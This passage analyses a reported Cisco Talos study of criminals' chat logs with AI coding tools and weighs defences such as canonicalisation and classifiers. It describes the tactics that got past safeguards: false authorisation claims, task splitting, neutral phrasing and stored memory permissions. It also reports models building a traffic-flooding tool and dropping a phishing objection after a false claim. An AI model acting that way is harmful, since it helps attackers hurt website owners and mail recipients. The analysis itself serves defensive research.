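Laboratory tests use attacks that researchers chose. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this*, published in August 2026, analyses what some criminals wrote, based on prompt logs and other files from tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. It reports no sophisticated encodings. Most often, the user claimed permission, for example by saying that they owned the target or were taking part in a security competition or a bug bounty (a scheme that pays people for reporting flaws). Some users also split a task over several sessions, described it in neutral words or stored a general authorisation in the assistant's memory.

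Some models asked for proof of authorisation, and one refused to attack a live website, but the refusals were inconsistent and often came too late. One model objected to a user's plans for flooding websites with traffic only after it had built the basic tool. Another user wanted to send a misleading "account update" to millions of addresses. The model called the plan close to phishing, then dropped its objection when the user claimed the recipients were former customers.

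A canonicaliser would have changed little in these conversations because the text was already plain. Preference tuning or steering could make a model refuse such requests more often, but the model would then also refuse people whose claims are true, unless the operator verified those claims separately.

These cases do not contradict the leaderboard, which records no universal jailbreak for cyberattacks on two of its systems, because Timm and colleagues tried to remove requests that had a plausible legitimate use. Many requests in the Talos logs had such a use, and whether they were harmful depended on who owned the machine. Constitutional Classifiers also had an easier task in this respect, since Anthropic tested them on weapons, where fewer people have a good reason to ask for detailed instructions.

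The logs are not enough to estimate how common each method is. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that the hackers exposed the logs online by accident, so careful attackers are probably missing. Talos gives no overall count of attempts or refusals, and in some cases could not tell whether a user was a criminal or a legitimate tester. The cases concern hacking, fraud and spam, so they are little evidence of how someone seeking a biological weapon would behave.

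The absence of encodings is also hard to interpret. Attackers have no reason to disguise a request when a plain claim works, but they might start if developers made such claims less effective. Some may have tried encodings earlier and given up because existing filters caught them. The logs are good evidence that canonicalisation would not have stopped these users, but not that an operator could safely do without it.
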